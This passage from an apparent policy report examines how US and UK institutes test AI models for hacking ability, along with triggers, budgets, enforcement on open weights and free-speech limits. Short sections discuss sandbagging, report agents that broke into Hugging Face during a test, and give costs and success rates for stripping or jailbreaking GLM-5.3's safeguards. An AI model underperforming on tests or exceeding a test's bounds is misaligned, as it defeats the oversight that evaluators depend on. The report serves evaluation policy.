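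Two of the example's assumptions are generous. The first is the number of dangerous models, which nobody knows. If it were 2 in 1,000, the same screen would raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one flagged model in 29 would be dangerous. The second is that the full review is perfect. If it catches only 90% of the dangerous models that reach it, the screen and review together find about 16 of the 20.

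### Tests that understate ability

Failing to show that a model has an ability is weak evidence that it lacks it. This is easiest to see with repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, the chance that testers see at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If K3's true success rate on the simulated network attack is 10%, testers would have had a 35% chance of missing the ability even with ten attempts. They would need 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. A criminal with the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

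Ordinary measurement error matters near a cut-off. GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores, 21.4% and 24%, would fall on either side of a cut-off of 23%.

Weak elicitation is worse than random error because it biases every score downward. If poor tools or too little time lowered all the scores in the worked example by one standard deviation, the screen would find only 12 of the 20 dangerous models. False alarms would fall from 49 to 4, so three-quarters of the flagged models would be dangerous, up from about a quarter. An agency that judged its screen by how often a full review confirmed the alarm would think the screen had improved, even though it missed eight dangerous models instead of two.

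A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only on tests, it would have to recognise them. DeepSeek V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in Concordia AI's evaluation, but that doesn't establish that it hid any dangerous ability. Testers who have the weights can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on a few similar tasks. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already.

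Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, because the model gets credit for tasks it didn't do. Testers therefore have to read the records of a test as well as the final score. In a hacking test, though, the cheating may itself be informative. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was better evidence of their hacking ability than a good score would have been.

### Tools added after release

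A screen measures what a model can do with the tools available on the day of the test. People later make the model more capable by writing better software for running it as an agent, connecting it to new programs or letting it work longer on each problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore applies its definition to whole AI systems as well as to the models inside them.

Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024 that regulators add a safety margin to allow for such gains. They expected models to improve gradually after the main training run, and thought these improvements were unlikely to let a model catch up with one trained on many times more compute. Nex-AGI's improvement of Qwen3.5 on one programming task looks less gradual, although it came from further training and not just from new tools.

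Adding a safety margin to a capability threshold means lowering the cut-off. In the worked example, lowering it by one step would add 50 full reviews a year. The margin should be larger for models whose developers plan to publish the weights. An agency can retest a closed model when better tools appear and ask its developer to restrict it, but if the weights have been published, the agency can only inform people of risks they already face.

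### Dangers outside the benchmark

Executive Order 14409 bases coverage only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. This gap matters for models like GLM-5.2, which trailed the best American models at writing exploits but gave fuller answers to sensitive biology questions. Part of the difference in biology answers comes from weaker refusals rather than greater knowledge, but a cyber benchmark would not detect either.

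An agency could add more benchmarks, at a price. If it ran a separate screen for each of the four areas in DeepSeek's policy, every screen cleared 95% of harmless models, and their errors were unrelated, the share of harmless models with at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

That is about 182 of the 980 harmless models, compared with 49 for a single screen. The real number would probably be lower, because a model that does well in one area tends to do well in others.

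These screens wouldn't work for some dangerous systems. Models that predict protein structures don't answer questions in English, and Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general models. A compute filter set for language models would therefore miss them too, so they need their own rule.

No agency can write a benchmark for a danger that nobody has thought of. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds rather than capability tests as the main trigger for pausing development, with capability tests used to adjust the thresholds. A compute threshold can't identify an unknown danger either, but it means that experts examine the largest models whatever those models score on tests, and the experts may notice something the benchmark left out.

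### The five models under a capability threshold

The table uses two cut-offs, one fixed and one moving. The fixed cut-off is one completed network attack in ten attempts, with the model tested without filters. The moving cut-off covers only models that match the best model at cyber tasks.

| Model | Fixed cut-off | Matches the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes, with one success | No |
| Composer 2 | Unknown | Probably not |
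| Claude Fable 5 | Almost certainly | Yes, at its release |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Rio 3.5 Open | Unknown | Almost certainly not |

Only a capability threshold covers K3 and Fable for the same reason, which is what they can do. But K3 meets the threshold because of a single success, where it could easily have failed, and a rule limited to state-of-the-art models would not cover it.

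No government has published cyber results for the three unknown models, so they are a practical example of the circularity objection. The break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 is only weak evidence of what its successor can do, whereas a screen would give a score. Anyone with the hardware could now screen Muse Spark and Rio using their published weights, but testers would need Cursor's help to separate the Composer 2 model from the product around it.

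## How AI safety institutes test models now

CAISI and UK AISI are best placed to measure the cyber abilities of Composer 2, Muse Spark 1.2 and Rio 3.5 Open. Neither has legal power over developers, so they test models that companies agree to show them and models that anyone can use or download.

### Agreements with developers

The American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

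On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI has published very few of the results, so outsiders can't judge how thorough most of these tests were.

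CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the model's ability in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, its resistance to hijacking, and its refusals of dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It therefore tested the model's safeguards, and gives little evidence of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

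UK AISI has operated since 2023 and, according to Just Security, is widely considered the most capable government body of its kind. Its tests have also helped settle a dispute about a developer's claims. When Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, some people dismissed the decision as publicity. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) points out that UK AISI then found that Mythos could complete the 32-step simulated attack with some reliability.

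Anthropic appears in NIST's two announcements, but the developers of the other four test cases (Meta, Cursor's parent company Anysphere, Moonshot and the city of Rio) appear in neither.

### No power to demand a model or stop a release

CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model. Ball and Frazier found no convincing law that would let the president require it. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used to make developers report their safety tests. The act lets the government put its own orders first, pay for the production of critical goods, and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier argue that the last of these powers exists to find weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't clearly fall under any of the three.

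CAISI can't block a release either, whatever its tests show. The Commerce Department did take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it used export law, which a different bureau administers. NIST can write testing standards under its existing powers, though Just Security notes that it can't make them binding. They become binding only if someone else adopts them. For example, defence contractors had to follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information once their contracts required it.

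A test can still be useful even if nobody can stop the release. Ball and Frazier propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before launch. If CAISI found that the model endangered important computer systems, it would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could draw on a federal fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses. Ball and Frazier expect companies to agree because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping the test. That is plausible for a large American developer with a reputation to protect, but much less so for a developer with no business in the United States. Two or three weeks is also a short time for a small town to fix its computers.

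Foreign developers are the largest gap. Without an agreement, the institutes can't see a foreign model until its developer offers it to the public.

### Three forms of access

The institutes have reached models in three ways, and each allows different tests.

| | Agreement with the developer | Public online service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest test | Before release | At the online launch | When the developer publishes the weights |
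| Developer's filters | Developer can switch them off | Normally on | Absent |
| Trained refusals | Developer can supply a version without them | Stay in place | Tester can remove them |
| Later retests | Need the developer's cooperation | Possible while the service lasts | Possible at any time |

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is the clearest example of testing a downloaded model. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, which could have introduced errors, so it reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check the setup. It left the model's trained refusals in place, so the safeguard results show how much help a person could get through clever prompts alone, which is less than a determined attacker could get.

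CAISI tested the American models in the same report by sending prompts to cloud services, so even a cooperative developer may keep a model's weights on servers that it or a partner controls.

Kimi K3 fit neither pattern, because the institutes tested it after its online launch but before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI say K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks but used several benchmarks for the other models, so K3's estimate is less certain. The published assessment doesn't cover biology.

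Downloading a model's weights gives testers the best access, but only after the weights are released. Testers can remove refusals, retrain the model to look for hidden abilities, and repeat the tests a year later with better tools, all without the developer watching. A rule that requires testing before release needs access earlier than that. For a foreign open-weight model, the days or weeks between an online launch and publication of the weights may be the only chance to test it while the developer can still decide not to publish them.

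### From test to publication

Releasing test results can take longer than running the tests. Daniel Remler, who then led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls in his Just Security essay that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek on 30 September, about eight months after R1's release. By then, DeepSeek had released newer models, which the report also covered.

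The K3 assessment was far quicker. Moonshot launched the model online on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The GLM-5.2 assessment fell in between, at 22 days by CAISI's dates. CAISI dates the model's open-weight release to 16 June and its own report to 8 July. But the report gives Zhipu's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have published or revised it at least nine days after the date on the cover.

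In *Red Lines*, his June 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release, and share any classified findings within the government and with suitable allies within 96 hours. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. At a minimum, testers would check for hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship.

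CAISI can probably meet that deadline for those three subjects, since it already has standard tests for them. Dangerous abilities are harder to assess in that time. The K3 assessment took two institutes seven days and still covered only part of one subject. A 72-hour report on a model's hacking ability could easily miss what a patient attacker would find, and readers might take a preliminary result to mean that the model is safe. Remler argues that even a preliminary evaluation is better than letting American companies adopt a model that no independent body has assessed. He is right, provided the agency keeps testing and revises the report.

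The deadline would be most useful for models that launch online first. If the 72 hours had started with K3's online launch, the report would have been due on 19 July, eight days before the weights came out. If a model is first released as a download, the report can help companies decide whether to use it, but comes too late to influence its release.

Political decisions have made publication less predictable. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the 2 June executive order. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still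 described the agency as having stopped publishing.

The pause can't have been complete, because the GLM-5.2 and K3 reports appeared in July and NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. Work on political bias seems to have disappeared, though. CAISI measured it in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained in a letter of 13 August that CAISI was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

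### Leadership and independence

The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor left after a few months. The Associated Press says that the successor resigned, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced out both men. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

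In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the agency to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money.

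A mandatory rule would increase the risk of political interference, because a test result could then delay a product worth billions of dollars, giving the developer a strong reason to lobby the White House. Moving the testers back to the Commerce Department wouldn't solve this by itself, because the DeepSeek-R1 results were held up there. A law could require the agency to publish at least a summary of each result by a fixed date.

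### How many models each trigger would send

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the roughly $80 million that the Associated Press reports for UK AISI. Remler doesn't itemise his estimate of $60 million for a robust American operation, but the British budget suggests that it is about right. In *Red Lines* he asked for at least $10 million to $20 million for Chinese models alone. A House committee has approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

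Some of the money has to go on computing. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. Storing them would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model would take more. The institutes also let K3 use up to 100 million tokens on each of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, so that one exercise could take a billion tokens.

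CAISI's record of two evaluations a month, or 24 a year, is a rough guide to how many it could handle under a mandatory rule. The table compares this figure with the number of models CAISI might have to test under different triggers. The two developer-based rows assume four major releases a year from each company, as Moonshot had in 2026 with Kimi K2.5, K2.7, K3 and K3.1 Pro.

| Trigger | Models to test each year | Basis |
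|---|---|---|
| Main Chinese developers | About 28 | Remler's seven companies |
| Any Chinese weights in the ancestry | Probably thousands | Includes every derivative |
| Closed, state-of-the-art models | About 12 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| All models, open or closed | Thousands | No other condition |
| More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Tens | Forecasts for the EU's threshold |
| More than $10^{26}$ FLOP | Perhaps 10 to 20 | Mostly the largest American developers |
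| Capability screen | 67 full reviews | The earlier example of 1,000 screened models |

These figures are guesses, but the differences between them are large enough to matter. CAISI could just about keep up with a rule limited to closed, state-of-the-art models or to models above the higher compute threshold. Under the capability screen, it would finish the first year 43 reviews behind, nearly two years of work at its present pace. It could not keep up with a trigger based on the ancestry of weights unless a second condition excluded weak models.

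If the cost of each evaluation stayed the same, a budget of $60 million would raise the pace to 144 evaluations a year, enough for every trigger in the table except the two that cover thousands of models. That estimate is probably optimistic, because some of the 40 evaluations may have been much smaller than a mandatory review would have to be. CAISI also has other work, since the AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, including research on security and voluntary standards. A larger budget also wouldn't immediately give the agency more experienced testers, and it has been losing staff.

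### Whether one country's test could count in another

It is wasteful for several governments to test the same model separately, and a developer that had to wait 30 days for each test would have good reason to complain. The American and British institutes have already shared the work. NIST lists a model they tested jointly before its deployment, around the end of 2024, and the K3 assessment repeated the arrangement for a Chinese model.

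The United States and nine or ten other governments (Remler has given both figures) share evaluation methods through a wider forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Sharing methods doesn't mean they accept each other's results. Remler notes that the network doesn't deal with policy and has no mandate to coordinate restrictions or exchange intelligence, and that some members hedge between the United States and China.

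A British test could count under an American rule only if both countries agreed on which version of the model to test, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, and how many attempts it got. Even then, scores would vary a little, as GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench results did. Each country could accept the other's measurements but apply its own cut-off, with a retest for any model that scored close to it. The current American cut-off is classified, so a British tester wouldn't know which scores were close to it.

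A country that relied on British tests of American models would also rely on the US government to allow British testers access, as UK AISI's loss of access to Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. An exemption for allied testing bodies would fix this with little downside.

Recognizing tests done in other countries could help most with foreign developers. Moonshot might submit an unreleased model to a testing body in a country that both the American and Chinese governments trusted, even if it would never send one to the NSA. American officials would then have to rely on a test they hadn't run, though they would have the right to repeat it once the weights were public.

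Remler instead proposes a small group of American allies that would meet monthly, agree on a common test for Chinese models and act together on the results. He would start with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, and dissolve the group if it achieved nothing measurable in its first year. The group could share secrets more safely than the existing network, and Beijing would find its joint findings harder to dismiss as American protectionism. But Chinese developers would have no reason to submit models early to a group that exists to act against them, so the group would mostly test models that were already public.

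## Enforcing a testing rule on downloadable weights

If a foreign developer publishes an untested model, no American agency can get the weights back, whichever trigger the law uses. A rule based on origin, compute or capability can cover Kimi K3, but Moonshot can ignore the rule, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, writes that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", which exaggerates a little for the largest models. At 2.8 terabytes, K3 would take more than six hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, but an order issued the next day to remove it would still come too late.

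However, an agency can give orders to American companies that distribute, host or use the model. The main ones are model repositories, cloud providers, coding platforms, ordinary businesses and government suppliers.

### Companies within reach of the law

A law could require a repository such as Hugging Face to list a covered model only after the developer shows that it passed testing, and to take down models that fail. The repository can easily find exact copies by comparing file hashes, which are short strings computed from each file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone could upload a failed model again with a trivial alteration. To catch altered copies, the repository would have to keep comparing the weights of uploaded models with those of failed ones. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were online within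 days of its release. A repository also can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, or the copies they exchange through file-sharing networks and foreign sites.

Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as K3, so most users would have to rent it from cloud providers, which a law could regulate. The law could forbid providers to offer a model that failed testing as a ready-made service, and could require them to check the identity of customers who rent large clusters. Providers would find it much harder to tell which model a customer runs on rented chips, because customers load their own files. Inspecting customers' files would also expose the confidential data of those who aren't running a failed model. Small jobs, such as removing a model's safeguards, would attract no attention. According to Vonk, Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of chip time to remove GLM-5.3's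 safeguards, which is eight chips for eleven and a half days.

Coding platforms know more about their models than outsiders do. Cursor knew that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so a law could have required it to tell the testing agency this and submit Composer 2 before launch. Cursor also has American customers to lose, which makes it a better target for enforcement than Moonshot. But it could tell the agency only what Moonshot had disclosed about the base model's training.

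A law could require ordinary businesses to keep a list of the models they run and to use only tested ones for sensitive work. A company can list the models its own engineers have installed, but it may not know which models are in the software it buys. If a supplier built a customer-service product on a renamed copy of Alibaba's Qwen, the buyer would probably learn this only from the supplier.

The government has the most freedom with its own suppliers, because it can set conditions by contract. JP Schnapper-Casteras, who argues against a ban in his Atlantic Council article, accepts that federal agencies can decline to buy particular AI products. A contract can also bind subcontractors, and a supplier that lies about its models risks a fraud case. These conditions could have effects well beyond government work. A CNBC report on Slashdot said that SpaceX, a large federal contractor, was going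 to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which would give Cursor's owner a reason to avoid Chinese base models. But a contracting officer who receives finished software has no reliable way to tell whether a programmer used Composer 2 to write it.

### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. The committees had spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's parent company, Anysphere.

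Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and made more than trivial use of them, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages and found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

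The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, had given the same figure for Hugging Face in August. The figure shows that Chinese models are popular, but it is a poor measure of how much American companies rely on them. Hugging Face has users all over the world, and one company may download a model once and run it for a year while another's automated system fetches a new copy every day. The three case studies don't measure that reliance either, since the committees chose them as illustrations. DoorDash's answer is more useful for designing a rule, because it shows that a large company can produce an inventory when asked.

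The committees' chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to "rip and replace". They argue that models are harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They are right that models are harder to trace, but replacing them looks easier, because it doesn't require physical work on cell towers. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.

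Replacing a Chinese model is a more serious problem. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that had to give up Qwen might therefore have to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one. This is why the first group of the report's twelve recommendations is about building an American alternative.

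Another group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product. They also recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically and barring them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal bar would have a narrow waiver process.

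The recommended bars use an origin trigger, so they would exclude a Chinese model that had passed every test. The bill of materials would be useful under any trigger. If CAISI found a flaw in a version of Qwen, a company with one could check within minutes whether it was affected. An analyst named Gogia, quoted on longform.social, says the bill should list the base model, the history of derivatives, the training data and where the model is hosted. He also wants continuous updates, because suppliers can change a model without a new purchase that would prompt a review. But each company relies on its supplier's list, so if a supplier leaves out the base model, every customer's list will be wrong too.

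### Tracing a renamed derivative

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on suppliers' word needs a technical way to identify which model another was built from. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network equipment maker Cisco on how country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product depends on and the behaviour it inherits from them.

The most reliable methods compare weights. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design and similar data. Further training usually leaves much of the original pattern in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang, uses this in a statistical test that calculates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two models had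 started from independent random numbers. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and the test correctly identified every pair with a shared origin.

A developer could disguise a copy by reordering its internal units, which changes the file but not the model's answers. Zhu and her colleagues therefore built a second test, which matches the models' internal activity and still works after such reordering. It can also identify which parts of a model came from another one. Hugging Face could use these methods because it has both files, but using them on a closed product like Composer 2 would require Cursor's help.

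For closed models, an investigator can compare outputs to judge whether one model derives from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena gave pairs of models the same prompts and checked whether the models agreed more often than unrelated ones do. Across more than 600 models, they found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derivatives. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for K3, so the error rates could be quite different for the models that matter most for a testing rule.

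The share of correct accusations also depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. Suppose a repository checks 2,000 uploads, 100 of which derive from a failed model, with a test that finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of unrelated models. It would find 85 derivatives, miss 15 and wrongly accuse

$$0.02 \times 1{,}900 = 38$$

developers, so nearly a third of its accusations would be false. That is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely, but not for removing them automatically.

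Distillation also makes output tests harder to interpret. A student model learns to answer like its teacher, so a high rate of agreement may not show whether a developer copied the teacher's weights or only trained on its answers. A law that treats these two cases differently would need more evidence than an output test provides.

### What it costs to remove safeguards

The chairmen write that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model, GLM-5.3, "for a few thousand dollars in compute". The figure comes from an experiment by Anthropic, and Vonk puts the cost at roughly $4,400. Removing the safeguards cut the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, without lowering its score on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours of chip time, or $1,200.

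Most people would not have to pay even $1,200, because once one person has paid it and posted the modified model, everyone else can download it for free. They still need data-centre hardware to run it, but they can rent that by the hour.

Some attackers wouldn't need to modify the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in simulated tests. Success rates ranged from 64% for rewording the request to 100% for editing the weights. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights.

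Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so their comparison suits their employer's business interests. But anyone with the weights can check the result, and the modified copies already online make it plausible. Zhipu's two-week delay in publishing the weights made little difference. According to Vonk, the company says it used the time to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model, but modified copies still appeared within days of release.

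The chairmen also describe GLM-5.3 as comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April. On one benchmark, Anthropic's testers got a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts with GLM-5.3 and 56 of 410 with Mythos Preview. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. The two assessments are compatible because American developers had released stronger models since April.

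The low cost of removing safeguards is another reason to test open models without them. Stronger refusals would still help with careless or impulsive users, but if an agency cleared GLM-5.3 because of its refusals, criminals could still use a version with those refusals removed.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The chairmen present a series of break-ins at South Korean banks as an early warning. Park (2026) reports that suspected AI-driven attacks had affected 16 financial companies by mid-October and exposed about 100,000 personal records (*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

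CrowdStrike investigated an attacker who had broken into several of the institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to look for ways into a network. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remain unconfirmed.

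The attack is better evidence of danger than a benchmark score, because banks actually lost data. It is weaker evidence for restricting Chinese models in particular. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. It is unclear whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model from downloaded weights or used it online. If online, DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the misuse and closed the account.

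A ban on American repositories and clouds would have done little to stop someone whose main server was in Hong Kong. Better security at the banks might have done more. Park reports that regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies they had reviewed by 8 October.

### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

Peng argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from using banned models while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He points out that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws. He thinks pushing a failed model underground would make it about as unattractive to ordinary companies as other things sold on the dark web.

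Both are right about different users. A bank or a travel company won't build its customer service on an illegal download, because it has auditors, insurers and a reputation to protect. A criminal group has none of these and needs only one copy. Suppose 1,000 companies and 10 criminal groups want to use a failed model, and a ban deters 900 of the companies but only one of the criminal groups. The number of users falls by about 90%, but nine of the 10 criminal groups still have access.

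The ban's success depends on why the model failed the test. If it failed because attackers can easily hijack its agents, the ban removes most of the danger, since the people at risk are mostly customers of companies that use the model. If it failed because it can break into company networks, most of the danger remains. The comparison with guns is also weaker here, because a ban can make guns scarce and expensive but can't make a file scarce.

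Some people fall between these two groups and would misuse a model if it were easy to download, but won't go looking for it. A ban would deter some of them. No one knows how many, but amateurs do plenty of damage in ordinary cybercrime, so the deterrence could be worthwhile.

A ban would also take the model away from defenders. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse July's break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. If American hosts had to remove such a model, American security teams would lose a tool that foreign attackers still had. An exemption for security work would reduce this harm, but dishonest users could claim it too.

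Schnapper-Casteras would avoid the problem by regulating "conduct, not code", for example by prosecuting the use of fraudulent accounts to copy a model and the theft of trade secrets. This works when investigators can identify the offender and a court can reach them, but punishment after a biological attack comes too late. Anthropic doesn't want a ban on open-weight models as a category, but it worries that biology favours attackers because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences take years. A single determined person could be enough, so controls on American hosts would help least against the worst danger.

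Only preventing publication would fully enforce a testing rule on downloadable weights, and that requires some influence over the developer. The Just Security article proposes making access to the American market depend on passing a test, and withdrawing access if later testing finds a flaw. Moonshot could lose American income under such a rule because it sells access to its hosted models. But a developer that mainly wanted to spread its models, or that had the Chinese state behind it, might give up that income.

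### The free-speech objection

A rule that forbids Americans to publish or share a file also raises a First Amendment problem, because courts have extended the protection of speech to some computer code since the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In *Bernstein* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that a mathematician didn't need a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the judges settled the question. Another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

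The argument for model weights builds on these cases:

1. The First Amendment protects code that people use to communicate ideas.
2. Researchers publish, study and modify weights to communicate ideas about AI.
3. A rule that bars publication until an agency approves is a prior restraint, a kind of restriction that courts treat with great suspicion.

The second premise is the weakest. A programmer can read source code, but nobody learns an idea by reading the 2.8 trillion numbers in K3's weights. Most people download K3 to use it. Researchers learn from weights by running experiments on them, so there is some expression to protect, but less than in the encryption cases.

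Even if weights count as speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting or linking to it, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any message. A rule based on measured hacking ability has a similar justification. A rule based on a model's sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict opinions.

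Moonshot can't bring this challenge for work it does in China, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Hugging Face and American users can bring it, and the court decided in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive political mail from abroad. The court upheld the law against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2025, but it relied on the government's concern about the personal data TikTok collected, whereas a local copy of K3 sends Moonshot no data.

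The rule's procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required states that licensed films to decide promptly and to provide quick review by a judge. A published test with a fixed deadline and a right of appeal might meet that standard. A secret cut-off like the one in the current federal framework would be easy to challenge in court.

Congress excluded "informational materials", such as films and news feeds, from the president's emergency economic powers, and federal judges relied on that exclusion when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology depend partly on the statute that grants those emergency powers. It is unclear whether weights count as informational materials, so Congress would do better to pass a testing law than to rely on these powers.

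The objection is weakest against conditions on what the government buys and rules on how models are used, such as a requirement that hospitals run only tested models, because neither stops anyone from publishing or studying the weights.

### Testing after release

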